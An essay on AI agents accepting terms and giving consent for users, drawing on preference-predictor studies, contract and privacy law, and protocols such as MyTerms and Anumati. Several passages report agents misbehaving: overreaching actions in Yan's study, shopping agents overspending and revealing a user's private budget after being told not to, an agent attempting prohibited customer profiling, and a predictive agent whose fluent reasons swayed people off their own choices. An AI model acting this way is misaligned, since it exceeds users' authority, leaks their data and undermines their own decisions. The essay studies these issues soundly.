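In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, recording their own choice in each before seeing the agent's choice and reasons. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next round.

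People agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, which is the headline result. But the agent's choice matched the person's original one in only 56 cases, about 75%. The other nine agreements came from the 19 cases the agent got wrong. In those nine, the person had just chosen the opposite, but then said that the agent's decision matched what they wanted.

They may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. Either way, 86.7% doesn't measure how well the agent predicted, because it had changed some of the answers it was supposed to predict. The sample is tiny and newer models may do better, but a more persuasive model would make this problem worse.

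### Hypothetical and actual consent

Suppose a shop correctly predicts that Ana would buy a coat at a certain price, so it charges her card and posts her the coat. She may decide to keep it, but she is entitled to her money back because nobody asked her. She would have consented if asked, which is *hypothetical* consent, but she did not give *actual* consent. Renzo's example of an infallible desire reader, which shows that a friend would like you to have their car, illustrates the same difference.

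In Brock's terms, the shop got the coat right but left out one part of self-determination, which is making the decision oneself. More accurate prediction can't supply that part, so this objection applies even to a perfect predictor.

Hospitals routinely use predictions of what patients would have wanted to guide decisions that someone must make without their permission. When a patient is unconscious, the surgeon has to do something, and doing what the patient would have chosen seems better than ignoring it. Defenders can cite this practice, but the prediction doesn't show that the patient gave permission. If a clinic knew only that Ana would agree to the device, it would have a good reason to offer it to her but no permission yet to fit it.

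They can also ask what Ana has lost if she would have said yes. In the case of the clinic's terms of service, she may have lost very little. In the case of her health data, she has lost at least the knowledge of where they are, which she would need to change her mind later.

### Whether there is anything to predict

Wrigley doubts that proxies can do what substituted judgment requires. He argues that, on the best theories of how people represent and simulate each other's thinking, it is virtually impossible for a proxy to reproduce another person's decision accurately. More fundamentally, he questions whether there is any "fact of the matter" about what the person would have decided.

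Ana might sign up for the device trial after a terrible night but decline after a good one, and nothing obvious makes either choice her real answer. Her choice could also depend on the wording of the form or who was asking. In a BMJ blog post, would-be developers of a resuscitation predictor describe a version of this problem. They couldn't decide whether to predict the instruction on the patient's file, the one she would have wanted there, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after discussing it.

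Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. A model trained on what Ana wrote last year may be accurate about her preferences then and still be wrong about what she wants now.

Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that this uncertainty is unavoidable when a patient is incapacitated. Relatives and doctors are also guessing if nobody can ask the patient, so it makes sense to compare methods and use the best one. This answers the practical worry well, but not the deeper one. If there is no fact about what the patient would have chosen, then no prediction of it is correct.

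A better reply is that many choices aren't like this. If Ana has refused every marketing list for ten years, she would refuse another on any day, however the form was worded. Wrigley's doubt applies to close decisions, and a predictor with uncertainty estimates could flag some of those.

One could also change what the model predicts. The philosopher Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the patient's actual choice or the choice most consistent with her values, and Earp and colleagues agree that it should be the latter. They think, for example, that if a morbid fear of needles stopped a patient consenting to drugs through a drip, doctors shouldn't withhold the drugs for that reason once she is unconscious. Values are steadier than moods, so they give the model a more stable target. But this approach abandons the idea that the proxy should choose as the person would have. It also doesn't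 carry over to Ana, because if she would refuse the trial out of fear, an agent that enrolled her because the fear was out of character would be overruling her.

### Evidence about people like me

Some critics of the original predictor object to the kind of evidence it uses. John and Sharadin argued that respecting a patient takes more than an accurate guess from population data. In its strong form, this view holds that decisions made for her should draw only on reasons and evidence that she considered, or would have considered. She may never have regarded her age or religion as a reason to refuse a ventilator, even though most people who share them may refuse one. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* likewise describes relying on such correlations as a threat to autonomy.

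Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, since its evidence would come from the patient. The model could cite some of that evidence. In their example, it cites an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. Relatives could read the email and judge how much it mattered.

It is uncertain how personal the prediction would be. Starke and Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might reproduce the views most common in its general training data, a particular risk for patients with unusual views. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. In support, they mention early models that had learned to write like particular people, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but imitating someone's writing is a different skill from making the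 choices that person would make.

Relatives rely on generalisations too, and probably no one would feel slighted because her agent assumed that she, like nearly everyone, would accept a shop's returns policy. The objection is stronger when the errors fall on the same people each time. A predictor that is correct for 90% of users may be repeatedly wrong about the rest because they have uncommon values. Those users would have the most reason to want to be asked.

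### A user who can be asked

All these medical proposals assume that the patient can't answer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* says that when a patient can take part, AI must not replace what she currently says she wants, because old records and digital traces may miss how her values have changed. Ana can answer a message, so her agent doesn't seem to need to predict her choice.

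But Ana couldn't give proper thought to every request, and a predictor could decide which ones to put to her. Nobody can fully check the medical versions, since the patient can't confirm the prediction and may not survive to comment on it. Ana's agent, though, could ask her about a sample of its predictions and find out how often it was wrong.

In a response to the P4 proposal, Ballantyne and Style suggested that P4 could draft a person's advance directive for her to edit and approve while she still has capacity. Ana's agent could do the same with request (b) by ticking the boxes it expects her to tick and asking her to confirm, so that she actually consents. But the nine reversals in the resuscitation study suggest that people sometimes accept a draft that contradicts what they would have written themselves. It would be safer for the agent to ask first and show its guess afterwards, at least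 for anything important.

### Choosing to be represented by prediction

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they wanted a surrogate or a predictor to decide their treatment. Earp and colleagues (2026) think that using a P4 should be the presumptive option if the patient is known to have wanted one. Families may resist this. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions get made.

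Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Decide whatever you predict I would decide." As long as she understands how the system works, most of the complaint about statistics no longer applies, because she has chosen to be represented that way. The complaint that someone could have asked her is also weaker, since she has said she would rather not be asked.

Ana has actually consented to a way of making decisions, so the difference between hypothetical and actual consent now causes trouble for a different claim. Brock holds that appointing a surrogate gives the surrogate a right to decide, including a right to make some poor choices, as well as providing evidence of what the patient wants. If an agent's authority worked like this, an honest mistake about Ana's wishes could still bind her, while a perfect prediction by a system she never appointed would not. Her authorisation would make the decision binding,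 and the accuracy of the prediction would matter mainly as a reason to give that authorisation.

If she tried to avoid this by authorising only correct predictions, the clinic couldn't tell whether it had her consent until somebody asked her.

Wrigley's doubt still applies when the user has authorised the agent to act on a prediction of her choice. If there was no fact about what she would have decided, the agent has made up a decision instead of predicting one. She might not mind this for a subscription, but it is harder to accept for the trial, where she needs to be able to stop.

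## The view that agents should refuse on users' behalf and law should fix the terms

A model that predicted Ana's choices perfectly would accept almost every set of standard terms, because she does. Several legal scholars think that such acceptances never meant much. If they are right, an agent's acceptances would mean little too, even if they matched Ana's exactly. The agent would do more good by refusing bad terms, while the law limits what the remaining terms may contain.

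The argument starts from the usual reason for enforcing a contract, which is that both sides agreed to it. Hardly anyone who clicks "I agree" knows the terms, and users usually can't change them anyway, so the click can't be what makes the terms legitimate. Having an agent click for the user is faster, but it doesn't make the terms more legitimate, because they stay the same and the user knows even less about them.

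The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin made an influential version of this case in her book *Boilerplate*. As Guggenberger (2024) explains, she contrasts two worlds. In World A, informed equals negotiate a contract. In World B, firms attach standard text, called boilerplate, to every sale. Courts justify enforcing contracts by describing World A, but most consumer contracts belong to World B.

In *Boilerplate*, Radin proposes that courts evaluate such text by the rights it affects, the quality of the person's consent and how widely firms use it. Her test helps judge request (a), the clinic's terms of service. An agent might improve the quality of Ana's consent to the arbitration clause, but she and every other patient who enrolled would still lose access to a court.

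### Pseudo-contract

Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, use the term *pseudo-contract* for text that courts enforce as a contract although the two sides never shared an understanding of it. They want courts to ask first whether the parties made a contract, and then, separately, whether the disputed text is part of it. To answer the second question, a judge would imagine the deal as a face-to-face conversation and ask whether the text could plausibly have been part of it if both people were trying to be clear and to say no more than they needed to.

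Their main example is the *New York Times* website. In 2024, a reader had to click "Continue" to open an article, and by clicking she agreed to terms of nearly 8,700 words and acknowledged a privacy policy of nearly 11,000. Nobody would listen to all that to read one article. On Kar and Yu's test, the reader has a contract with the newspaper, but it doesn't include the passages about tracking her reading and disclosing her data to third parties. The newspaper could get real agreement to these practices by offering separate buttons, such as one for a private service and one for a personalised service that involves selling her data, perhaps at different prices.

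This would disrupt business less than one might think. Much of the policy only gives contact details, restates California law or describes uses of data that readers already expect, so the newspaper doesn't need anyone to agree to those parts.

Agents make the test harder to apply because they can read 11,000 words in seconds. The clinic could argue that it communicated its terms to Ana's representative. If a court accepted this, pseudo-contract would count as contract again, even though Ana understood no more of it than before. Kar and Yu could answer that the meaning must be common to the parties, and that the agent isn't a party. Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to treat what the agent read as something Ana knew.

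### Murky consent

Solove thinks that consent to the use of personal data can't be fixed. Short privacy notices leave out what matters, and people don't read long ones. Even experts can't fully foresee what algorithms will do with the data. Making consent more explicit can make things worse. For example, people click on cookie banners to get rid of them, but the firm then has a record of their express consent and may feel entitled to do more with their data.

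Ana's agent would leave an even more impressive record, a log from a system that had parsed the policy. So delegated consent could make it easier for firms to defend their practices without making those practices any more justified.

Solove doesn't want to abolish consent. The state would then have to decide on almost every use of data, and some people are happy to trade their data for discounts. He proposes a status between consent and its absence, *murky consent*, which would give a firm only a weak licence to use the data. The firm would have four duties:

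- to obtain consent by a method that suits the risk, without trickery;
- to respect people's reasonable expectations about how it will use their data;
- to put their interests before its own;
- to avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society.

Under these duties, it would matter much less whether Ana or her agent clicked on request (b), which asks her to share her health data with the clinic's partners. If the partner is a laboratory that analyses sleep recordings, the sharing is probably within her reasonable expectations. If it is an advertiser, it probably isn't, and neither her click nor her agent's would make it lawful. Solove also thinks that the duty of loyalty would invalidate arbitration clauses unless arbitration left consumers' rights and power intact.

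Solove's proposal would often leave firms unsure whether their use of data was valid. He intends this, because he hopes the uncertainty will make them cautious. That seems reasonable for a data broker, but a small clinic might fairly ask for clearer rules. It is also unclear how far a business that charges for its services can put its customers' interests before its own.

Those who regard consent as a fiction disagree about how much the law should fix. Kar and Yu say the law should generally avoid rules that stop people from voluntarily sharing their data, because people have a moral right to share it. Solove would sometimes override a person's agreement. *Boilerplate and Consent* describes a different approach, which the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar outlined in a review of Radin's book. This approach considers how boilerplate affects consumers' well-being, so an arbitration clause that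 nobody read might be acceptable if it lowered the price of treatment enough to compensate patients for what they lost.

None of this shows that consent to request (d), the device trial, isn't real. Trial staff can explain the device in person and answer questions, and some people do refuse to take part.

### Agents that turn terms down

Pasquale and Carter consider what would happen if courts adopted Kar and Yu's approach and firms had to make short, clear requests. For people who would delegate even those decisions, they propose *automated consumer agents* that would mainly turn down objectionable terms, without trying to negotiate better ones. A user would describe in ordinary language what she wanted to avoid, or answer a short interview, and the agent would extrapolate from what she said. They compare this to Five Wishes, a short form on which people record what care they want at the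 end of life.

Software could do part of this job before the current generation of language models. Pasquale and Carter cite CLAUDETTE, a 2019 project that trained on fifty consumer contracts and detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses. Newer systems may well do better. An agent could also watch for changes to terms, which people can hardly do themselves. Kar and Yu cite an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally.

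But the clinic can turn Ana away if her agent rejects its terms. Pasquale and Carter suggest a law that would stop firms from cutting off existing customers who refuse new terms. They model it on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which bars businesses from discriminating against consumers who exercise their privacy rights. This would protect an existing patient, but Ana is still enrolling. To protect her too, the law would have to say which terms the clinic may not insist on. So agents that refuse work best alongside laws that fix some of the terms.

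#### Who supplies the agent

Pasquale and Carter warn that firms that want data could jointly develop lenient agents and promote them as privacy tools. They call this the "NetChoice" approach, after an American trade association that challenges regulation in court for technology companies. App stores might rank strict agents below lenient ones. A lenient agent might play down the risks of bad terms, or collect data itself on the pretext that it needs the data to explain the terms. Ana would struggle to notice, because she uses the agent to avoid reading the terms.

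Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license agents, fund public ones, or make suppliers legally responsible for advancing their users' interests. Suppliers seem unlikely to accept that responsibility voluntarily, since the large developers accept no duty of loyalty in their consumer terms. The European Law Institute has proposed that suppliers disclose conflicts of interest, but Pasquale and Carter point out that consumers would ignore this notice as they do others.

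#### Good deals that add up badly

Their other warning applies even to a perfectly loyal agent. Suppose a banking app offers Ana a small discount if she lets it track what she does in her other apps. She may reasonably think the discount is worth it. But once enough customers agree, the bank has a detailed picture of their lives, and it may earn far more from that than the discounts cost. Modelling Ana's preferences better wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be right that she wanted the discount.

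Pasquale and Carter suggest that regulators could require firms to pay people at least 66% of the expected value of their data, or royalties in the same proportion. They offer the figure as a starting point, and expect firms to hire valuation experts to argue that the data contributed very little. Higher payments would share the gains more fairly, but would also give people more reason to sell. They think strong regulation of data collection may be the best solution, and treat consumer agents as a fallback mainly because they consider such regulation extremely unlikely at the US federal level.

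### Why refusing is different from granting

If Ana's agent refuses request (b), the clinic owes her exactly what it owed her before. The agent hasn't given up any claim of hers, so nobody needs to explain how software could do so. A mistaken refusal is also usually easy to correct, since Ana can share her data later, whereas she may never get every copy back if her agent shares it by mistake.

Solove adds that refusing everything is easy to automate, but accepting some requests requires weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefit in each case. He doubts that an automated system can do this well.

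The difference matters only if the agent lets Ana decide on the terms it doesn't reject. If it accepts them automatically, it also accepts every bad clause it misses, and she may be bound by those clauses under American statutes on electronic contracts.

Refusing sometimes requires an agent to act. Under the *notice-and-choice* approach common in American privacy law, a firm posts a notice and treats people as having consented if they don't opt out, so an agent that overlooks the opt-out page has in effect consented for its user.

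Even a successful refusal may achieve little. Kar and Yu examined Burger King's British website, where a banner offered an "Accept All Cookies" button and a much less visible "Decline". Declining didn't stop the cookies that the company considered necessary, or tracking by other technologies. To opt out of Google Analytics, which measures traffic to the site, users had to go to a page run by Google. If Ana's agent told her it had declined tracking there, she would have a false sense of security.

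### When a refusal is costly

Suppose the clinic has one appointment left this month and gives it to the first patient who accepts its terms. Ana's agent rejects the arbitration clause, and someone else gets the appointment. Ana keeps her right to go to court, but she sleeps badly for another six weeks, and accepting the clause later won't bring the appointment back. For someone with a more urgent illness, the delay could do permanent harm, whereas the clause would matter only in a later dispute with the clinic.

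So a refusal tends to protect a person's rights, but it may not protect her other interests. Refusals are also likely to hurt people with few alternatives the most. A patient with only one sleep clinic nearby can't let her agent be as selective about terms as a patient in a city with ten.

Defenders can reply that the clinic caused the problem by making treatment depend on the clause, and that the law should forbid that. This is a good reply for requests (b), (c) and (d), since the clinic can treat Ana's insomnia without sharing her data with advertisers, reading her contacts or enrolling her in a trial. The reply is weaker for terms a clinic may need, such as a cancellation fee, and it doesn't help anyone whose agent has to act before the law changes.

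The agent will often have a better option than refusing. It could leave the data-sharing box blank, ask the clinic to hold the appointment and message Ana about the arbitration clause. If she doesn't answer in time, it should compare the two possible mistakes and how hard each would be to undo. For an urgent appointment, that comparison probably favours accepting an ordinary arbitration clause. It wouldn't favour accepting the trial, even if only one place were left. Refusing could still be a serious loss for a patient who had tried every other treatment, which is a reason to ask her about trials before the agent starts work.

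### Opt-out signals and authorised agents

Solove mentions two failed attempts to have software express people's privacy choices. P3P let browsers compare a site's privacy policy with the user's settings, and Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent sites a request not to track the user across the web. Both began with fanfare but became irrelevant. Solove cites research that found neither the United States nor the EU had legally enforced the Do Not Track signal.

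Global Privacy Control is a newer signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. The software is no more sophisticated than Do Not Track, but regulations under the CCPA back the signal, so a Californian business can't treat it as a mere request. In 2024, Solove thought it was too early to say whether Global Privacy Control would succeed.

California also lets a consumer appoint an *authorised agent* to make privacy requests for her, such as asking a business to stop selling her data or to delete it. Under the state's rules, this agent must be a person or a business, so Ana's software couldn't be her authorised agent, but the company that runs it could. Both arrangements help consumers exercise their rights, whereas consent settings can also grant permission.

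### MyTerms

A new technical standard reverses the usual roles, so that the website has to accept the user's terms. The standard, IEEE 7012-2025, comes from the engineering association IEEE (2026), whose board approved it on 4 November 2025. IEEE published it on 20 January 2026 and lists it as active. Its nickname, MyTerms, comes from Customer Commons, an organisation that worked on the standard. It works like this:

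1. An independent, non-business organisation keeps a list of standard privacy agreements, much as Creative Commons offers standard licences for artists' work.
2. Ana chooses one or more agreements that she would accept.
3. Her agent presents her choice to the website, which can accept one of the agreements.
4. If they agree, both sides or their agents sign electronically, and each keeps a matching record for use in any dispute.

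*Your AI Agent Just Agreed to Something. Did You?* (Welsch, 2026) reports that MyTerms has five preset agreements. The strictest lets a firm deliver its service but not capture data, while others allow more sharing in return for a more personal service. Ana could learn what five agreements mean, which she could never do with the policies of every site she visits. Her agent would then carry out a choice she understood. But MyTerms covers only privacy, so it could help with request (b) and not with the arbitration clause or the trial.

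A technical standard can't make the clinic accept her terms. InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) says the standard is meant to replace cookies, but IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* sets the more modest goal of promoting its adoption, with planned work that includes training, certification programmes and a white paper. Welsch argues that businesses will benefit because customers share more useful information when they trust the terms. That is plausible for a financial adviser, but less so for a firm that makes its money by selling data. Unless the law requires firms to respond, they could easily ignore MyTerms as they did Do Not Track.

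### Whether agents could bargain instead

Critics can say this view gives up on consent just as consent is becoming possible. Consent to standard terms was a fiction because people had no time to read them, no expertise and no one to negotiate with. Capable agents could remove all three obstacles and bring consumers for the first time into Radin's World A, where contracts are actual agreements.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagines agents negotiating with each other and involving people only when they need specific guidance. Mouttotos (2025), in *A Requiem for the "Illusion" of Consent in Consumer Contracts?*, expects AI shopping assistants and "robot lawyers" to make retailers rethink their marketing. Ana's agent might offer the clinic five euros more a month to drop the arbitration clause, or let the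 clinic share her recordings with university researchers but not with insurers. Paying a lawyer to arrange this would cost more than the subscription. A law that fixed the same terms for everybody might rule out trades that both sides would welcome.

This objection is serious, but an agent can bargain only if the other party is willing. Pasquale and Carter think almost no firms would negotiate over privacy terms, because platforms write those terms to satisfy regulators and courts, not individual customers. Even IEEE 7012 does not cover negotiation, and Welsch says developers are still building the protocols that would let agents negotiate its agreements.

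Agents must also be good at negotiating. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopped for a mobile phone. They paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. They also routinely revealed the user's private budget limit after being told not to. Newer agents may be more discreet. But even a very good agent would have to negotiate with the clinic's own agent, and it couldn't give Ana another clinic to go to if the talks failed.

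Where clinics compete, refusal could achieve some of what bargaining is meant to achieve. A clinic now loses few patients by adding a harsh clause, because few notice it. Kar and Yu point out that firms that give up hidden tracking must raise prices or accept lower profits, while their competitors keep tracking. If thousands of agents rejected harsh clauses, the disadvantage could shift to the firms that used them.

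Neither refusal nor individual bargaining solves the problem of the banking app, because one customer's data are worth little until the bank combines them with everyone else's. An agent that negotiated for thousands of customers might get a better price, much as unions negotiate privacy protections for their members at work. But Ana would then get terms that suited the group, which might not be the ones she would have chosen.

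## How specific an authorisation must be, from one general grant to asking every time

Ana has to tell her agent something about what she wants if it is to get terms that suit her and not just the average customer. The five positions disagree about how much she must tell it. People who treat the agent's click as Ana's own act think "enrol me" is enough. For people who think medical consent must come from her in person, even a page of instructions may be too little for the device trial. Most workable arrangements fall between these views, with the agent following a rule for some requests, using its own judgement for others and messaging Ana's phone about the rest.

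### Buchanan's information argument

Allen Buchanan, Brock's co-author, raised a general doubt about deciding things in advance. He was writing about advance directives, in which people record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Wrigley sets out a simplified version of the argument:

1. A patient's decision is ethically valid only if she is adequately informed.
2. She can never be adequately informed about all the conditions she might develop, or all the treatments that might become available.
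3. So a decision she makes in advance may not be informed, for instance if a new treatment appears after she has lost capacity.
4. So a decision she makes in advance may not be valid.

The argument counts against any standing authorisation, not only medical ones. When Ana said "enrol me", she hadn't seen the clinic's terms and didn't know it was running a trial.

But the conclusion is only that advance decisions *may* be invalid. A person can be well informed about the situation that arises without being informed about everything that might. Someone who has been through three courses of chemotherapy and writes that she doesn't want a fourth knows what she is refusing. Wrigley therefore thinks the argument doesn't affect very specific directives about treatments the person understood, as long as the information still holds. Similarly, if Ana tells her agent never to share her health data with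 insurers, she knows enough for the rule to be valid, even though she can't name the insurers.

Wrigley notes, however, that a directive can be so specific that it hardly ever applies, or so general that nobody is sure how to apply it. If Ana approves arbitration under one organisation's rules, her approval doesn't apply if the clinic names another. If she approves "anything reasonable", the agent has to decide what is reasonable. This is partly why people appoint proxies, who can respond to events that a written directive doesn't cover. An agent with written instructions is partly a directive and partly a proxy, so Buchanan's problem still applies to whatever the instructions leave open.

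### Updating the authorisation

Wrigley takes the argument as a good reason to update directives regularly. Updating is much easier for Ana than for a patient who may lose capacity without warning. Every few months, her agent could send her a list of the new kinds of request it has met and ask whether her rules still suit her.

Updating the rules doesn't help with a request that arrives between updates, so the agent has to ask, wait or guess. Ana may also approve her old rules without rereading them, in which case the update only makes them look current.

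### Consenting to a class of acts

A second reply is that people can be informed about a kind of act without knowing each instance. Medical research relies on this. Someone who gives blood to a research collection often can't know which studies will use it, so she consents to a general type of study, usually on condition that an ethics committee approves each one. Bioethicists call this *broad consent*.

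Ana could do the same with request (b), the sharing of her health data, by allowing "university sleep research that an ethics committee has approved". She wouldn't know which projects would use her data, but she would know roughly what she was agreeing to. Whether permission for a class of requests is specific enough depends on whether the members of the class are alike in the ways that matter to her. Most cancellation policies are alike in those ways, but "the clinic's partners" are not, since the phrase could cover both a laboratory and an advertiser.

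Broad consent also needs somebody to check that each case belongs to the class. In research, that is partly the committee's job. In Ana's case, her agent or the clinic would do it, and the clinic has an interest in interpreting the class broadly. The class also can't be so wide that it amounts to blank consent, which the Bavarian commissioner rejects.

### Choosing how to be asked

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed *meta consent*, under which people choose in advance how they want to be asked for permission to reuse their health data in research. One person might want a separate request for every study that uses her genetic data, but give general permission for her blood pressure readings. Another might refuse all research use of his data.

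This answers Buchanan, because Ana can decide that she wants to hear about medical requests without knowing what future requests will be. She could tell her agent to accept ordinary terms, never touch her contacts, and ask her about anything involving her body.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of authorising an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing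 private information.

The third group blocked less of the agent's overreach than either of the others, even though they had thought about their limits beforehand. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, and about 14 less than the automatic review. Their rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

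The rules partly explain this. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions, and when the agent asked, they tended to say yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature made people more permissive. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that any request that still reaches them has already passed some check.

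"Ask" can still be a good answer, and for the device trial it is clearly the right one. But someone who answers "ask" to nearly everything gains little from deciding in advance, and still depends on reading the prompts carefully when they arrive.

### Declining to know

The last reply is to reject Buchanan's first premise. Patients are allowed to decline to hear about the risks of an operation and still consent to it. So it seems a decision can be valid if the person either was informed or knowingly declined the information.

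Ana might say, "I don't want to see the terms, just accept them." Many people would, and it would be odd to insist that she read them. But she needs to know what kind of information she is declining. A patient who waives the details of an operation still knows that it is an operation and roughly what it is for. Ana knows that clinics have terms, so she can waive the details of request (a), but she can't have waived information about a trial she had never thought of.

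One could also ask how much she must know about the risks of not knowing. A sensible answer is that she must know more when more is at stake. Requiring her to know everything would make a waiver impossible. She needs to know very little for a subscription she can cancel, but before letting the agent share her health data, she should at least know that some recipients might keep it for good.

### When the terms change

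Suppose Ana's rules were good and her agent accepted the clinic's terms under them in January. Those terms allowed the clinic to change them later, as websites' terms commonly do. In June the clinic adds a clause that lets it sell sleep recordings. The agent books her next appointment as usual, and the clinic treats that as acceptance.

If Ana authorised her agent in January to accept "whatever terms the clinic has from time to time", she agreed in advance to almost anything the clinic might add. If she authorised only the January text, the agent has been acting without authority since June. A more sensible reading is that her authorisation covers changes of a kind it already covered, such as a new cancellation fee of similar size, but not the sale of her recordings, though this works only if the agent notices when the terms change.

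Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, who proposed the protocol in *Anumati*, once built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted. It blocked anyone who hadn't accepted the latest one. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. He concluded that the system offered perfect *proof of acceptance*, but no evidence that anyone had understood the terms or kept to them. He thinks agents could provide *proof of adherence* as well, which is a record of how the agent applied the terms each time it acted. His protocol works roughly like this:

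1. The service publishes its terms in a form that software can read, and gives each clause a permanent label. A clause that changes its meaning gets a new label, so an agent can see exactly what is new.
2. The agent records, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. It can accept some clauses and dispute others, and the service then blocks only the functions that depend on the disputed ones.
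3. Before each action, the agent records which clause it checked, whether it decided to go ahead, stop or refer the matter upwards, and why.
4. The agent goes through the terms again if the service changes them, if it starts acting for a different person, or if the agent itself changes.

The last trigger matters when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, because the new model may interpret a clause differently from the model that accepted it. The protocol therefore attaches each acceptance to a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings.

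In a demonstration, an agent that produced marketing reports accepted the terms of a data analysis service. It then tried to use the service to profile customers' behaviour, which the terms prohibited, and the protocol stopped it. The protocol allowed a second request, for a statistical analysis.

Kadaboina acknowledges that the service can't verify what an agent reports about its own understanding and configuration. An agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, although the record would make its bad faith easier to prove. He also leaves open whether an agent partway through a long task should get a grace period when terms change, and which changes to an agent are large enough to matter.

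Ana has a more basic reason to want something extra. Adherence here means that her agent keeps to the clinic's terms, whether or not they match what she wants. Her agent could analyse the clause about selling recordings perfectly, write down its reasons and accept it without telling her. She could find out afterwards from the record. To protect her beforehand, the agent would have to refer such clauses to her, and it would need a rule about which ones she cares about.

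The Legal Context Protocol, a draft standard from the software company Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, is a simpler way to settle which version of the terms applied. A merchant publishes its terms at a fixed web address, and the agent can store a digital fingerprint of the document with the payment. If the clinic later produced a different text, the fingerprints wouldn't match. According to the association's June 2026 announcement, *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the record proves what the terms were but doesn't make them enforceable.

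### Choices that the law lets people store

Some lawmakers want people to be able to choose once and have websites respect that choice afterwards. Under a German ordinance that took effect in April 2025, a user can store her cookie decisions with a consent service recognised by the federal data protection commissioner, and the service passes them on to websites that choose to take part.

The German scheme stores what a user decided about a particular website when she first visited it, but doesn't let her write a general rule for sites she has never seen. This largely avoids Buchanan's problem, since the stored consent is as well informed as the original decision. However, it only spares her from making the same decision twice for one site.

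The European Commission went further in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, would require websites to accept consents and refusals sent as automated signals, for example by the user's browser. Media companies would be exempt. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

A stored refusal works well as a blanket rule, because a person who refuses all tracking doesn't need to know who wanted to track her. Stored consent for websites she has never visited is harder to defend, since she doesn't know who will receive her data or why. Like MyTerms, both schemes deal only with data.

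### When an agent should stop and ask

Whatever Ana decides in advance, some requests will fall outside it. The agent needs a rule for when to ask her to confirm, and published proposals differ considerably on when it should.

In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned, lawyers at the American firm Fenwick, advise developers to build agents that pause and show the user the terms before accepting them. At a minimum, they say, the agent should keep a record and show the user the accepted terms afterwards. Their reasons are partly commercial, because a platform may throw the agent out or sue its developer if the user isn't bound by the platform's terms.

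Ana can refuse the terms only if her agent shows them to her before accepting. Afterwards, she can at best complain, cancel or ratify what it did, though that may be good enough for a subscription with a cooling-off period.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, an advisory part of the draft standard, uses money and novelty instead. It suggests involving a human if:

- the commitment is above a set amount;
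- the terms fall under a jurisdiction the agent hasn't met before;
- they name an unfamiliar body to resolve disputes;
- the agent has never dealt with the counterparty;
- something else about the transaction looks anomalous.

In the worked example in *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol, a company lets its agent sign for anything below $10,000. The agent proposes a $25,000 annual commitment, so a person reads and approves the terms before the agent signs.

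Ana's first enrolment would trigger at least one of these conditions, because the clinic is new to her. But suppose the clinic offers her the trial after she has been a patient for a year. The trial is free, the clinic is familiar, the law is the same and nobody mentions arbitration, so the agent can sign unless it finds the offer anomalous. The list seems to have been written for companies that buy services, and it is sensible for them. Patients could not rely on it unless it also included bodily risk and sensitive data.

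Spending limits also leave many choices open in ordinary shopping. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent may choose a nonrefundable fare and add insurance while staying within the budget, though the traveller never approved either.

PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts large or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block anything. The halt would come from the policy the buyer sets for her agent, so an agent with no such policy can follow the standard without ever asking anyone. The draft also allows a "supervisor agent" to approve in place of a human, in which case Ana would have delegated the confirmation too.

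Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use the kind of act and its consequences to decide when an agent needs extra confirmation. They would require it for irreversible transfers of money, changes to security settings, the deletion of important data, medical or legal communications, legally binding submissions, and messages or transactions that materially affect other people. This list covers all of Ana's requests fairly well, including her friends' phone numbers. But the phrase "legally binding submissions" is too broad. Read literally, it includes every set of terms that anybody accepts online, so Ana would again have to click through them herself.

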